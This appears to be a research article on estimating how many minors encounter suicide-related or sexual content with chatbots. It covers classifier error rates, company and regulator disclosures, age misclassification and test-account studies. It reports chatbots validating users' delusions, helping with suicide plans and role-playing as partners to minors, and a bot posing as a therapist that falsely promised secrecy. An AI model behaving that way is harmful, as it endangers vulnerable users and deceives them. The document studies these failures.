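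OpenAI did not publish its classifier's sensitivity or specificity, or say whether it had corrected the percentages for errors. If 0.15% is the share of users the classifier flagged, its specificity must have been at least 99.85%, because otherwise false alarms alone would have exceeded 0.15%. The true rate would be zero if specificity were exactly 99.85%, and 0.3% if there were no false alarms and sensitivity were 50%.

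The figures also don't give a separate rate for minors. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that ChatGPT is open to users from the age of 13, with a parent's permission under 18, so the 0.15% mixes teenagers with a much larger number of adults. If a tenth of users are minors and the rate among adults is 0.13%, the rate among minors must be 0.33%. If the adult rate is 0.16%, the minors' rate must be 0.06%. A difference of 0.03 percentage points in the adult rate, far too small for anyone outside the company to detect, changes the minors' rate more than fivefold.

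OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT a year later, as Chakarian reported in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (2026). A rate for teenagers could be compared with the 0.15% only if OpenAI had kept the same definition, classifier and weekly period.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the updated model avoided disallowed content on 93.3% of test cases about self-harm intent, up from 87.4%. OpenAI built the test from cases that its earlier models had handled badly, so the remaining 6.7% is not the share of suicidal users who received a harmful reply. For real conversations, OpenAI reported only an estimated 65% drop in replies that fell short of its standards on suicide and self-harm. It didn't give the starting level, so the number of users who received such replies is unknown.

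### When most flags are wrong

If the true rate is 0.15%, a classifier with 80% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity flags 619 of every 100,000 users, or 0.62%. Only 120 of these users, about one in five, are real cases. A company that published the flagged share would overstate the true rate fourfold.

If the company knows both error rates, it can recover the true figure with a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

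prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

A survey researcher can use the same correction for teenagers who deny an experience or claim one as a joke. Here it gives (0.0061925 + 0.995 − 1) ÷ (0.8 + 0.995 − 1) = 0.0015, the true rate of 0.15%.

The correction works well only if the company knows the specificity almost exactly. In the example, the formula subtracts 0.5 percentage points of false alarms from 0.62 points of flags, which leaves 0.12, so an error of 0.1 points in the specificity would be nearly as large as the remainder.

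| Sensitivity the company assumes | Specificity the company assumes | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (correct) | 99.5% (correct) | 0.15% |
| 80% | 99.6% | 0.28% |
| 80% | 99.4% | 0.02% |
| 80% | 99.3% | −0.10% |
| 70% | 99.5% | 0.17% |
| 90% | 99.5% | 0.13% |

A ten-point error in the sensitivity matters far less than an error of a tenth of a point in the specificity. To measure the specificity, the company has to check how many users without suicidal thoughts the classifier flags. If reviewers checked 2,000 such users and found ten false alarms, the standard error would be 0.16 points, more than the true rate. Reducing the standard error of the corrected estimate to 0.015 points would take about 350,000 users. Even then, the specificity could change within weeks, for example if thousands of pupils started asking for help with essays on Hamlet.

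These problems shrink quickly as the behaviour becomes more common, so the same classifier would do much better among the 10,000 invented teenagers. The last column of this table shows the estimate if the company wrongly assumes a specificity of 99.4%.

| True share | Real cases flagged | False alarms | Flags that are right | Corrected estimate with the wrong specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% (sexual role-play) | 640 | 46 | 93% | 7.9% |
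| 2% (told a chatbot they wanted to die) | 160 | 49 | 77% | 1.9% |
| 0.15% | 12 | 50 | 19% | 0.02% |

OpenAI's warnings about measuring rare events are a weak excuse for not counting sexual role-play. If such role-play is anywhere near as common as Maheux and colleagues found among monitored children, a company that knew which of its users were minors could closely estimate its frequency with an ordinary classifier.

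### Reading a sample by hand

A company can avoid depending on the specificity by having people read some of the flagged conversations to estimate the precision, which is the share of flags that are correct. If reviewers read the conversations of 500 flagged users and confirm 97, the precision is 19.4%. Multiplying this by the 0.62% of users who were flagged gives 0.12% of all users as confirmed cases. The standard error is only about 0.011 percentage points, because the sample comes from the small group where most real cases are.

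This leaves the 30 cases that the classifier missed among the 99,381 unflagged users in every 100,000. Dividing the 0.12% by the classifier's 80% sensitivity would account for them, but measuring sensitivity requires finding missed cases. If reviewers read the conversations of 2,000 randomly chosen unflagged users, they would expect to find 0.6 cases and would most likely find none.

The classifier's scores make the search easier. Suppose that 2,000 of every 100,000 users score just below the threshold, and that 25 of the 30 missed cases are among them. The company sorts users into three groups, called strata, and draws a separate sample from each:

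| Stratum | Users per 100,000 | Real cases | Users reviewed | Standard error added (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 619 | 120 | 500 | 0.011 |
| Just below the threshold | 2,000 | 25 | 500 | 0.010 |
| Everyone else | 97,381 | 5 | 1,000 | 0.022 |

The company multiplies the share of cases found in each sample by the size of the stratum it came from and adds the results. The overall standard error is 0.027 percentage points, less than a third of the 0.087 the company would get by reviewing 2,000 users picked at random.

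Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the large group with low scores. Reviewers will usually find no cases among the 1,000 they read, but the rate in that group could still be as high as about 0.3%, twice the true rate for all users. The company has to rely partly on the assumption that the classifier seldom gives a suicidal user a very low score. That assumption is most likely to be wrong for teenagers who use slang or write in a language the classifier handles badly.

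Reviewers also make mistakes, and if they wrongly labelled one in every 1,000 low-scoring users as suicidal, the estimate would rise by about 0.1 percentage points. The clinicians who worked with OpenAI agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. They were judging the chatbot's replies, but deciding from a few lines of text whether a teenager is serious about suicide is probably no easier. Review also requires strangers to read some of the most private things users have written.

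### A week is not a year

OpenAI's figure covers a single week, and the yearly share again depends on how far the same people recur. It is still 0.15% if they are the same every week. If each week's users are an independent draw from everyone on the platform, it is

1 − (1 − 0.0015)^52 = 0.075

or 7.5%, fifty times as high. The truth must lie between these extremes, unless people deliberately avoid repeating themselves. If half of each week's cases were the same people all year and the other half were independent draws, the yearly share would be about 3.9%. Nobody can choose between these figures from the weekly rate, so nobody can compare 0.15% with a survey that asks about the past year.

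The company could count how many different accounts it flagged over twelve months, but false alarms also accumulate. A specificity of 99.5% means that the classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of unaffected users each week. If these errors are random, 23% of unaffected people who use the chatbot every week will have at least one false alarm within a year, and the yearly count will consist almost entirely of mistakes. If the errors mostly concern the same people, such as novelists who write about suicide, far fewer users will be wrongly flagged. To get a yearly figure, the company therefore has to review a sample of the users it flagged over the year rather than reuse the weekly precision.

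The denominator also changes. Someone who opens ChatGPT once a year counts toward one week's total, while a daily user counts toward all 52, so weekly rates mostly reflect frequent users.

### What other companies have disclosed

Anthropic has published rates of potentially harmful conversations, but they are per conversation and not about minors. Its researchers found a severe potential for Claude to distort the user's view of reality in about one conversation in 1,300, value judgments in one in 2,100 and actions in one in 6,000, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The share of users affected depends on how many conversations each has. A user who had ten independent conversations would have a 0.77% chance of at least one with a severe potential for distorting their view of reality. Anthropic also runs a classifier on Claude.ai that scans active conversations for signs of suicide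 or self-harm, so that it can point users to help.

Even a good count from Anthropic would provide little information about teenagers, because the company's terms restrict Claude to adults. According to Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), Anthropic relies on users to report their own age, and relatively few teenagers say they use Claude directly. Meta and Google have no well-known counts of this kind for minors or adults.

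The closest look inside the companies that sell AI companions comes from eSafety. In October 2025 it sent legal notices to Character.AI, Chai, Nomi and Chub AI, asking how they had protected children from July to September that year. Among other things, it asked for the error rate of each tool they used to detect harmful material:

- Chub AI had no error rates for any of its tools.
- Nomi had once had them for some tools but no longer recorded them.
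- Chai rated its tools' error as high, medium or low.
- Character.AI replied that its monitoring did not produce an error rate but involved prevalence testing and measuring precision and recall, which is another name for sensitivity.

Character.AI has a point. eSafety defines the error rate as the percentage of all predictions that are wrong, which is a misleading measure for rare events. The classifier with 80% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity makes 529 errors per 100,000 users, an error rate of 0.53%. A program that never flagged anyone would miss all 150 real cases and have an error rate of only 0.15%. Precision and recall are much more useful, because

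prevalence = flagged share × precision ÷ recall

which in the example is 0.62% × 0.194 ÷ 0.8, or 0.15%. If Character.AI measures these things, it has nearly everything needed to publish a prevalence. Its answers as eSafety published them contain none of the numbers. Chai said that it tracked how often users engaged in conversations on prohibited topics, so it too seems to have had a relevant count.

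eSafety did publish the number of user reports that each company had confirmed as breaches of its terms of service worldwide:

| Company | Pornography | Child sexual exploitation and abuse | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 3,164 | 1,527 | 642 |
| Chai | 504 | 8 | 28 |
| Nomi | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Chub AI | not in its terms | 47 | not in its terms |

These figures depend on each company's rules as much as on what happened. Chub AI's terms didn't mention pornography, so pornography reported there could not count as a breach. The figures also depend on users' willingness to complain, and minors who wanted the role-play or feared losing their accounts probably seldom did. *Beyond Her* (Deng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Character.AI had more than 28 million monthly users in mid-2024. If it had about as many a year later, it confirmed one self-harm report for every 44,000 monthly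 users.

eSafety got its only prevalence figures for children by asking them. In its 2026 survey of 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17, 4% of the 13- to 17-year-olds who had used an AI companion or assistant said that it had chatted with them about kissing or sex. That is a direct question, so some teenagers probably denied it.

### Who can check the figures

eSafety can compel companies to answer, but it did not test their answers. It relied on their duty to respond truthfully, and it withheld some details from publication, including information that could affect public safety.

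In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to file special reports. TeckNexus' *FTC 6(b) Probe Targets AI Chatbot Companions* lists them as Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* gave each company 45 days to answer and required an official to swear to the answers. The FTC demanded statistics on how common sexually themed replies were, for all users and by age group, including under-13s and teenagers aged 13 to 17. It also demanded monthly complaints by age group, the methods companies used to detect harm, and any internal metrics on how minors used the product.

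These data would go well beyond what the companies have published, but they still might not give the share of minors affected. The FTC's question about sexual material concerns the chatbot's replies, so a company could answer with a share of replies. The order also does not explicitly require sensitivity and specificity, though a full account of detection methods ought to include them.

The public may see only part of the answers, because the FTC reports confidential commercial information in aggregate or without naming the company. In June 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told the regulatory news service MLex (2026) that the agency's report was still to come. He said it could give lawmakers empirical evidence in a debate that has relied on anecdotes and prominent incidents.

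The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires companies that offer companion chatbots to report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year, starting on 1 July 2027, how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year. They must also describe their procedures for responding to suicidal thoughts. The office will publish the data.

A count of referrals is a poor measure of suicidal users, and a company can lower it by detecting less. Suppose two companies each have a million users, 1,500 of whom are suicidal, and each sends one referral notice to every user it flags. The first company's classifier has 80% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity, so it sends about 6,200 notices. The second company's classifier has 20% sensitivity and 99.99% specificity, so it sends about 400. The second company looks fifteen times safer, although it has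 offered help to 300 suicidal users and the first to 1,200. Referral counts also include repeated notices to the same person.

These figures are hard to interpret because the law limits the report to the listed items. A company can't include its number of users in the report or split the notices by age, although it could publish both elsewhere. The law requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation but gives no guidance on which methods qualify, as the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, noted.

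An earlier version of the bill would have provided better data. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243* (2025), the July 2025 version would have required companies to report how often they detected suicidal ideation and how often the chatbot brought the subject up. It would also have required regular independent audits of the platforms, with companies publishing summaries. Counting the cases in which the chatbot raised suicide would have helped separate a fault in the product from a user's own distress. The enacted law includes none of these requirements. Trade associations including TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed the July version.

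### Research without handing over the chats

Independent researchers have less access than regulators. Deng and colleagues wanted to follow users of role-play companions over time but couldn't record conversations on Character.AI because of limited platform access and ethical constraints. Instead, they built an imitation with characters modelled on 500 popular ones and recorded 17,305 exchanges with 102 adults. Most participants found the imitation at least as good as they had expected. It can show how conversations develop, but not how many people have harmful ones on the real platform.

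A company can also let outsiders choose the questions while it keeps the conversations. Anthropic has tried this with a few research groups since February 2026. Claude reads a sample of conversations and answers the researchers' fixed set of questions about them. The tool tallies answers to multiple-choice and numeric questions, and groups answers to open-ended questions into clusters with short descriptions. Researchers could use such a system to ask whether a conversation contains sexual role-play and whether the user or the chatbot introduced it.

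This gives outsiders control of the definition, which matters a great deal, but the error rates remain unknown. Claude classifies the conversations and will mislabel some of them. Researchers could measure its sensitivity and specificity by adding invented conversations with known labels to the real ones. The test would be only as good as the invented conversations, and testing for a very rare event would require hundreds of thousands of harmless examples. Anthropic also decides who takes part, and it chose groups it already knew and trusted, which is understandable in a pilot but would be a weakness in an audit.

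### Why companies publish so little

The companies' stated reasons are partly technical. OpenAI argues that for very rare events, small differences in method can greatly change the result, and the arithmetic supports this. Character.AI and Chai told eSafety that their systems did not produce the metrics it had requested. Nomi had seven staff, none working only on safety, so it may have lacked the people to measure much. Companies can also ask the FTC to treat their figures as commercially confidential, and publishing actual conversations would violate users' privacy.

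Critics reply that companies haven't earned the trust they ask for. When OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, child-safety experts said it must first prove it could be trusted, as Bonifacic reported in *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Later tests gave them some support. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no parent account received an alert. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts. The missing alerts don't prove that OpenAI's counts miss the same conversations, since a company may set a higher threshold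 for alerting a parent than for counting a conversation. But they are a reason to ask for the sensitivity of both systems.

The technical objections support publishing error rates more than they support publishing nothing. If a company published the flagged share, the precision and the estimated recall, readers could see how uncertain the result was. None of these numbers identifies a user, and they reveal far less about how to evade a filter than a list of banned words would. Confidentiality is a stronger reason to withhold a company's revenue or model designs than to withhold how many of its users are minors in distress.

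Companies have a less creditable reason, which they don't mention, for not publishing counts. While disclosure is voluntary, the companies that look hardest for harm will appear to have the most of it. OpenAI measured suicidal intent and published a result that journalists could immediately convert to more than a million people a week. Nomi stopped recording its error rates, and Chub AI did not look for self-harm in what its users typed, so neither had a comparable number to publish.

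## How fear and false ages distort chat records

Even a company that published its error rates would count only what users type into its own app, under the ages it has on file. Chat logs don't depend on teenagers answering questions honestly, but a teenager who expects punishment can still keep a harmful chat out of the count for minors by using coded words, choosing an app that keeps no records, or giving a false age.

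### False birth dates, borrowed accounts and coded words

The most popular chatbots require users to be at least 13, yet 36% of 9-year-olds and 55% of 11-year-olds in the Youth AI Safety Institute's survey had used a chatbot or companion. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) reports a YouGov poll in which 40% of 11- and 12-year-olds in France said they used general-purpose AI at least weekly. Some of these children probably sit beside a parent or use a school product. A child who opens an account alone has to give a false birth date, so the company counts an 11-year-old as a teenager or an adult. A 10-year-old who claims to be 13 can still be misclassified years later, because the company's records will show them as 18 when they are 15.

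A teenager can also use an adult's account, so that a girl's conversations are recorded as her father's. Deleting a chat, or using a temporary mode that keeps it out of the history, mainly hides it from a parent who checks the phone. The company still counts the chat if its classifier runs during the conversation, but may miss it if the classifier runs later on stored text. Coded wording, such as "unalive" instead of "kill", can keep the classifier from recognizing a harmful chat.

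Finally, a teenager can move to another app. Each of these choices affects the three kinds of chat record differently:

| What the teenager does | Company's count | Monitoring keyboard on the child's phone | Donated chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a false birth date | Appears as an adult | No effect | No effect |
| Uses a parent's account | Appears as an adult | Records it if typed on the child's phone | Usually missing |
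| Deletes the chat | Depends on when the company counts | Records it | Missing |
| Uses coded words | Classifier may miss it | Classifier may miss it | A human reader may recognise it |
| Moves to a small app | Missing | Records it if the app is on the researchers' list | Missing unless researchers ask about that app |
| Borrows a friend's phone | Appears under the friend's account | Missing | Usually missing |

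### How OpenAI estimates age

Companies have begun to estimate ages instead of relying only on what users tell them. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), its system considers the age a user gave, how long the account has existed, the times of day it is active, and usage patterns over time. If the system is unsure, ChatGPT treats the user as under 18. An adult wrongly treated as a minor can restore full access by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-checking company. The help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds that the system may consider the general topics a user discusses and can override a stated birth date, and that an account's category can change.

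Treating doubtful cases as minors makes sense for protection, because an adult with too many safeguards is usually better off than a child with too few. It works less well for measurement, because adults greatly outnumber minors on most platforms, and a small error rate among adults can put many of them in the minors' group.

Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's system classified minors as adults about 12% of the time. The Decoder, citing the same report, puts the number of under-18 users at about 100 million a week, so the error would affect about 12 million minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes the opposite error, in which adults are stuck in the teenage version. Some of them see proving their age as an invasion of privacy, and those who refuse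 to prove it stay in the minors' group.

Suppose the 10,000 invented teenagers share a platform with 90,000 adults. As before, 8% of the teenagers have had sexual role-play with a chatbot in the past 30 days, and suppose 2% of the adults have. The system classifies 12% of the minors as adults and 5% of the adults as minors (the 5% is invented). For simplicity, the company detects every case of role-play.

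| Age errors | Users classified as minors | Of these, users with role-play | Reported rate for minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 800 | 8.0% |
| 12% of minors pass as adults, at random | 8,800 | 704 | 8.0% |
| The same, and 5% of adults count as minors | 13,300 | 794 | 6.0% |
| Both errors, but 20% of adults have role-play | 13,300 | 1,604 | 12.1% |
| Both errors, but half of the affected teenagers pass as adults | 13,300 | 490 | 3.7% |

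Missing minors at random lowers the number of cases but not the rate. Misclassified adults do change the rate, because they make up a third of the supposed minors (4,500 of 13,300), and they can push it either way. If a is the share of supposed minors who are really adults, then

reported rate = (1 − a) × minors' rate + a × adults' rate

A company that knew *a* and the adults' rate could solve this for the minors' rate. In the third row, that gives (6.0 − 0.34 × 2) ÷ 0.66, or 8%. In the last row it gives only about 4.5%, because the formula leaves out the 400 affected teenagers whom the company classified as adults. That row is also the most realistic in one respect, because teenagers who want sexual role-play have the strongest reason to claim to be adults.

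Using conversation topics to estimate age makes this worse, because the topic then helps decide which age group a conversation is counted in. If sexual talk makes a user look older, the system will remove affected teenagers from the minors' group, and if talking to anime characters makes a user look younger, it will add adults who do so. Character.AI went further for a time and judged age by the type of character a user chose, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*. Comparing age groups on such a platform partly measures the company's assumptions about what teenagers like.

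Appeals mostly reveal adults misclassified as minors, because an adult in the teenage version has a reason to send a selfie to prove their age, while a 15-year-old in the adult version has no reason to complain. The company therefore has to look for the misclassified minors itself, for example by verifying the ages of a random sample of users.

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) used a language model to pick out Reddit posts by 13- to 17-year-olds. In a test on 1,000 posts, 95.4% of those the model attributed to teenagers were theirs, but it found only 74.0% of the teenagers' posts. Together with its overall accuracy of 90.8%, these figures imply that it missed about 81 of 311 teenagers' posts and wrongly included 11 of the other 689. With the same error rates on the invented platform, adults would still make up 16% of the supposed minors.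 The researchers couldn't verify the posters' ages, so the true error rates may be higher.

### Bans, parental alerts and a bankruptcy sale

A teenager who expects a chatbot company to act on their age or words has a reason to disguise them. Character.AI gave teenagers such a reason on 29 October 2025 by announcing that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November, after several lawsuits accused it of endangering children, as Nolan reports in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (2025). It first limited chats to two hours a day, then reduced the limit to zero, according to ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025). Teenagers could still make videos and stories with the characters.

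Before the ban, a teenager who admitted to being 15 got a restricted chatbot, but afterwards they got no chatbot at all. Signing up with a false age was easy, at least at first, and *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young Character.AI users, attributes this to weak enforcement.

The ban also changes what the company's statistics can measure. Suppose the invented platform bans minors from chatting, but 2,000 of the 10,000 teenagers pass as adults, including 400 of the 800 who had sexual role-play. The rate of new sexual role-play falls to zero among recognised minors, because they can't chat, and rises from 2% to 2.4% among supposed adults. A company that looked only at minors' accounts would conclude that it had eliminated the problem, although half of the affected teenagers still used its chatbots in the same way.

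OpenAI chose a milder rule. Since August 2026, ChatGPT has automatically placed users in a teenage version if they say they are 13 to 17 or the system estimates that they are under 18. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the chatbot should refuse romantic or sexual role-play with these users, and parents who have linked their accounts are notified in limited high-risk situations. OpenAI has since added notifications about eating disorders.

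The two parts of the rule probably distort the records in different ways. Refusing role-play gives teenagers a reason to lie about their age, while the notifications give those who are thinking about suicide a reason to hint, write about "a friend" or say nothing. According to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026), parents can't read the conversations through these controls, but a frightened 14-year-old may not know or believe that. The fear also doesn't depend on how well the alerts work, since teenagers have no reason to have read about the tests in which no parent received one.

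Character.AI's bankruptcy gave users another reason to be careful. Its owner filed for protection from creditors on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), and sought a buyer for the platform. In November, 42 attorneys general opposed the sale of private chats from more than 21 million US accounts, including 2.1 million registered to minors, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). The data for sale included IP addresses and the internal risk scores the company had given users it flagged, as Hong reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (2026). The attorneys general argued that state law bars the sale, particularly of sensitive chats and those users wrote as minors, and asked the court to at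 least exclude children's conversations.

On 2 December the company chose a winning bid of more than $32 million, subject to a court hearing on 7 and 8 December. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) promises that the buyer will not receive under-18 users' accounts or data associated with them. Other users' chat histories will move with the platform so those users can keep using it. The announcement doesn't explain whether "under-18" refers to the age a user gave or the age the company estimated. Either way, the promise can't protect a 15-year-old whom the company believes to be an adult. It also doesn't clearly cover chats that a current 19-year-old wrote at 16.

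Many teenagers won't have followed the court case, but those who did learned that a company may offer their chats, and even the fact that it flagged them, for sale. This could make them distrust other services too. In *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (2026), Jones quotes a Character.AI chatbot that had posed as a therapist during tests by two consumer groups and promised, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me."

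### Evidence that rules change behaviour

The evidence that people censor themselves under surveillance comes mostly from adults. In 2016 the legal scholar Jonathon Penney reported that traffic to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell abruptly after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's disclosures about US internet surveillance became public. A teenager whose mother may get an alert faces a more definite risk than those readers faced from a distant agency, which suggests a stronger effect. But a teenager in distress may also need the conversation more than an encyclopedia reader needs an article. No published study appears to have compared what teenagers write to a chatbot before and after they learn about parental alerts.

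The evidence that young people get around age rules is better. In Thorn's survey, roughly three in ten minors had lied about their age to join a platform. This shows that evasion is common, but not how much a new rule increases it.

Although the Character.AI ban affected one large platform on a known date, the available figures don't show whether minors stayed. Under-18s made up about 10% of the platform's 20 million users, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore* (Jones) reports that the site had about 184 million visits a month when the ban began. No comparable later figure has been published, and such a figure would count visits instead of people and would not separate minors from adults. A year later, 2.1 million US accounts were registered to minors, but many may have been inactive.

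The available evidence on migration comes from journalism. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) found Reddit threads full of teenagers pleading for alternatives to Character.AI, and developers of small apps advertising to them there. One developer admitted he was trying to capitalise on the departures and estimated that his core users were roughly 16 to 25. Many of the apps required only a ticked box as proof of age. OpenCharacter, whose founder said most chats were romantic or sexual role-play, collected no data on age.

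This is good evidence that some teenagers moved but weak evidence of how many. OpenCharacter's founder claimed 100,000 users. Even if all of them were former under-18 users of Character.AI, which is very unlikely, they would be 5% of the roughly 2 million the ban affected. Another app had fewer than 400 users. Dozens of such apps could together have many users, and some teenagers went to bigger uncensored services, but nobody has counted them.

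### Reading a fall in flagged conversations

Suppose a company's classifier finds 80% of sexual role-play and raises no false alarms. After the company introduces a rule for minors, the classifier flags 320 of the invented teenagers in the next month instead of 640. The rule may have worked, so that only 400 of the 800 still have role-play. Or all 800 may have continued, with 400 now passing as adults. Another possibility is that 400 moved to an app with weaker safeguards. Finally, all 800 may have continued on the same accounts but used coded wording that cut the classifier's sensitivity from 80% to 40%.

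Other data would help to distinguish these cases:

| Data | Less role-play | False ages | Coded wording | Migration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of unflagged chats from minors' accounts | Fewer missed cases | Fewer missed cases | More missed cases | Fewer missed cases |
| New adult accounts on devices that minors used before | No change | More | No change | No change |
| Minors' accounts that fall silent | Little change | More | No change | More |
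| Records from the child's device across many apps | Less role-play | Same amount, same app | Same amount, if people read the text | Same amount, other apps |

A company could do the first three checks itself, although linking accounts by device would intrude on users' privacy and mistake some parents for their children. It would also have to apply the same age system and content classifier to chats from before and after the rule. OpenAI introduced age prediction in the EU later than elsewhere, so it could compare the EU with other places over the same weeks, which would help rule out school holidays or a new model as the cause of any change.

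Only records from several apps can show migration directly. Maheux and colleagues' keyboard data end in September 2025, two months before Character.AI's ban, so a second round covering 2026 would allow a comparison. It would need many more children, since only about 130 children in the related study had used Character.AI. Traffic to companion sites is a cruder measure but covers more people. An analysis that The Bureau of Investigative Journalism cites put UK visits to 110 such sites at between 46 and 91 million a month. Repeating it would show whether visitors moved between sites, but not how old they were.

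Character.AI's logs from before November 2025 are the natural baseline for studying its ban. If the sale goes ahead on the announced terms, the new owner will receive none of the data that the company attributes to minors. This protects the children who wrote those chats but prevents the new owner from calculating the pre-ban rate. The company could calculate it before the sale closes, which it expects around 31 December, and publish only the totals.

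## Combining surveys, records, test accounts and case reports

Surveys miss teenagers who deny what happened, and chat records miss those who avoid being recorded. Researchers can sometimes use one source to measure the errors in another, if both cover the same behaviour, period and group. Test accounts and case reports are harder to combine with surveys and records. Neither shows how many teenagers are affected, though readers can easily mistake their results for prevalence figures.

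### How often a chatbot fails a test

A researcher with a test account poses as a minor, sends the chatbot chosen messages and records the replies. The result is a share of messages or conversations, not of teenagers. For *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), testers at Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half before OpenAI launched its version for teenagers in August and half afterwards. Psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource. On accounts registered as 13-year-olds, ChatGPT mentioned a hotline, a professional or another medical resource in reply to 77% of the 201 before the launch and 74% after it. It refused every request for sexual or romantic role-play, but it answered as a partner when testers wrote to it as one, for example by asking whether it was cheating on them.

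The institute's test of parental alerts is harder to interpret. Conversations of up to an hour on more than a dozen new accounts produced no alerts, while accounts that testers had used for weeks produced four. The institute concluded that alerts depend more on an account's history than on the severity of a message. OpenAI replied that alerts start working only about three hours after a parent and teenager link their accounts. According to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), the company said that most of the testing may have ended before then.

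The institute stands by its conclusion because testers had linked some of the accounts for more than three hours, but it doesn't say how many accounts. If there were only five, getting no alerts would be consistent with up to a 45% chance that an account triggers one. The accounts that produced alerts were also paid, while the new accounts were free.

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared six products. A language model played six people in a suicidal crisis, including a 13-year-old girl and a 17-year-old boy, in 960 conversations of 20 turns each. Another model labelled harmful behaviour in the chatbots' replies, such as glorifying suicide or helping with a plan.

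| Chatbot | Conversations with at least five instances of harmful behaviour |
|---|---|
| Character.AI (three characters) | 85–93% |
| Grok 4.3 | 83% |
| Replika | 77% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% |

The products differ greatly, but the percentages depend on the length of the test. GPT-5.5 behaved harmfully at least once in 48% of conversations. If its replies were independent, each would have about a 3% chance of being harmful, and a five-turn test would have found harm in only 15% of conversations. Character.AI had ended open-ended chat for minors before these tests, so the simulated 13-year-old presumably used an account registered to an adult, and her results apply to girls who evade the ban.

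### Reports without a denominator

Case reports show that a harm occurs and how it unfolds. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts that people submitted to The Human Line Project, a support group. Affected people wrote 95 of them, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote 90. Clinicians found descriptions consistent with delusions in 102 reports, and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. Four reports described a death by suicide.

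The researchers warn that the reports don't indicate prevalence. ChatGPT appears in 126 of them, about one for every seven million of its weekly users, but that figure mostly reflects how few people know of the group and want to write to it. The percentages within the collection don't describe affected users in general either. Relatives and others reported loss of insight 38 percentage points more often than affected people did, as one would expect, since people often can't recognise it in themselves.

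Only 13 of the reports concerned minors, and 12 of those came from the young people themselves. Parents may not have known what was happening, or the group may mostly reach the families of adults. The collection is weak evidence about teenagers but more useful for designing tests and surveys. Where the reports gave the length of chatbot use, the median was 12 months, so a test on a new account could miss harms that take months to develop.

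### From test results to numbers of teenagers

Researchers can use a test result in an estimate if they know how many teenagers send the kind of message that was tested:

teenagers who get a poor reply = teenagers who send such messages × chance of a poor reply

In the invented population, 200 of the 10,000 teenagers have told a chatbot that they want to kill themselves. The institute's testers got no crisis resource for 12% of the suicide and self-harm prompts that called for one. If each of the 200 teenagers told the teenage version of ChatGPT once, 24 would get no crisis resource at that rate. The institute's overall failure rate of 26% would raise the figure to 52, but it also covers prompts about subjects such as psychosis and eating disorders.

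If each of the 200 sent five such messages and the failures were independent, 94 would get at least one reply without a resource. If the failures always affected the same teenagers, perhaps because of how they write, the number would still be 24. The number of senders may also be wrong. If a survey with a clear warning about referrals finds only 80 of the 200, as in the earlier example, the estimate could be as low as 10. So the answer could be anywhere from 10 to 94, even if the 12% failure rate is exactly right.

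The failure rate found with test accounts probably differs from the rate in minors' real chats, because testers wrote the prompts. A real 14-year-old may hint, use slang or mention suicide in the middle of a story, and a chatbot may handle these messages better or worse than scripted ones. Researchers could reduce this problem by taking test prompts from donated chats, in the proportions in which teenagers send them. Companies also update their models, so a failure rate measured in September may be wrong by December.

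### Comparing answers with logs

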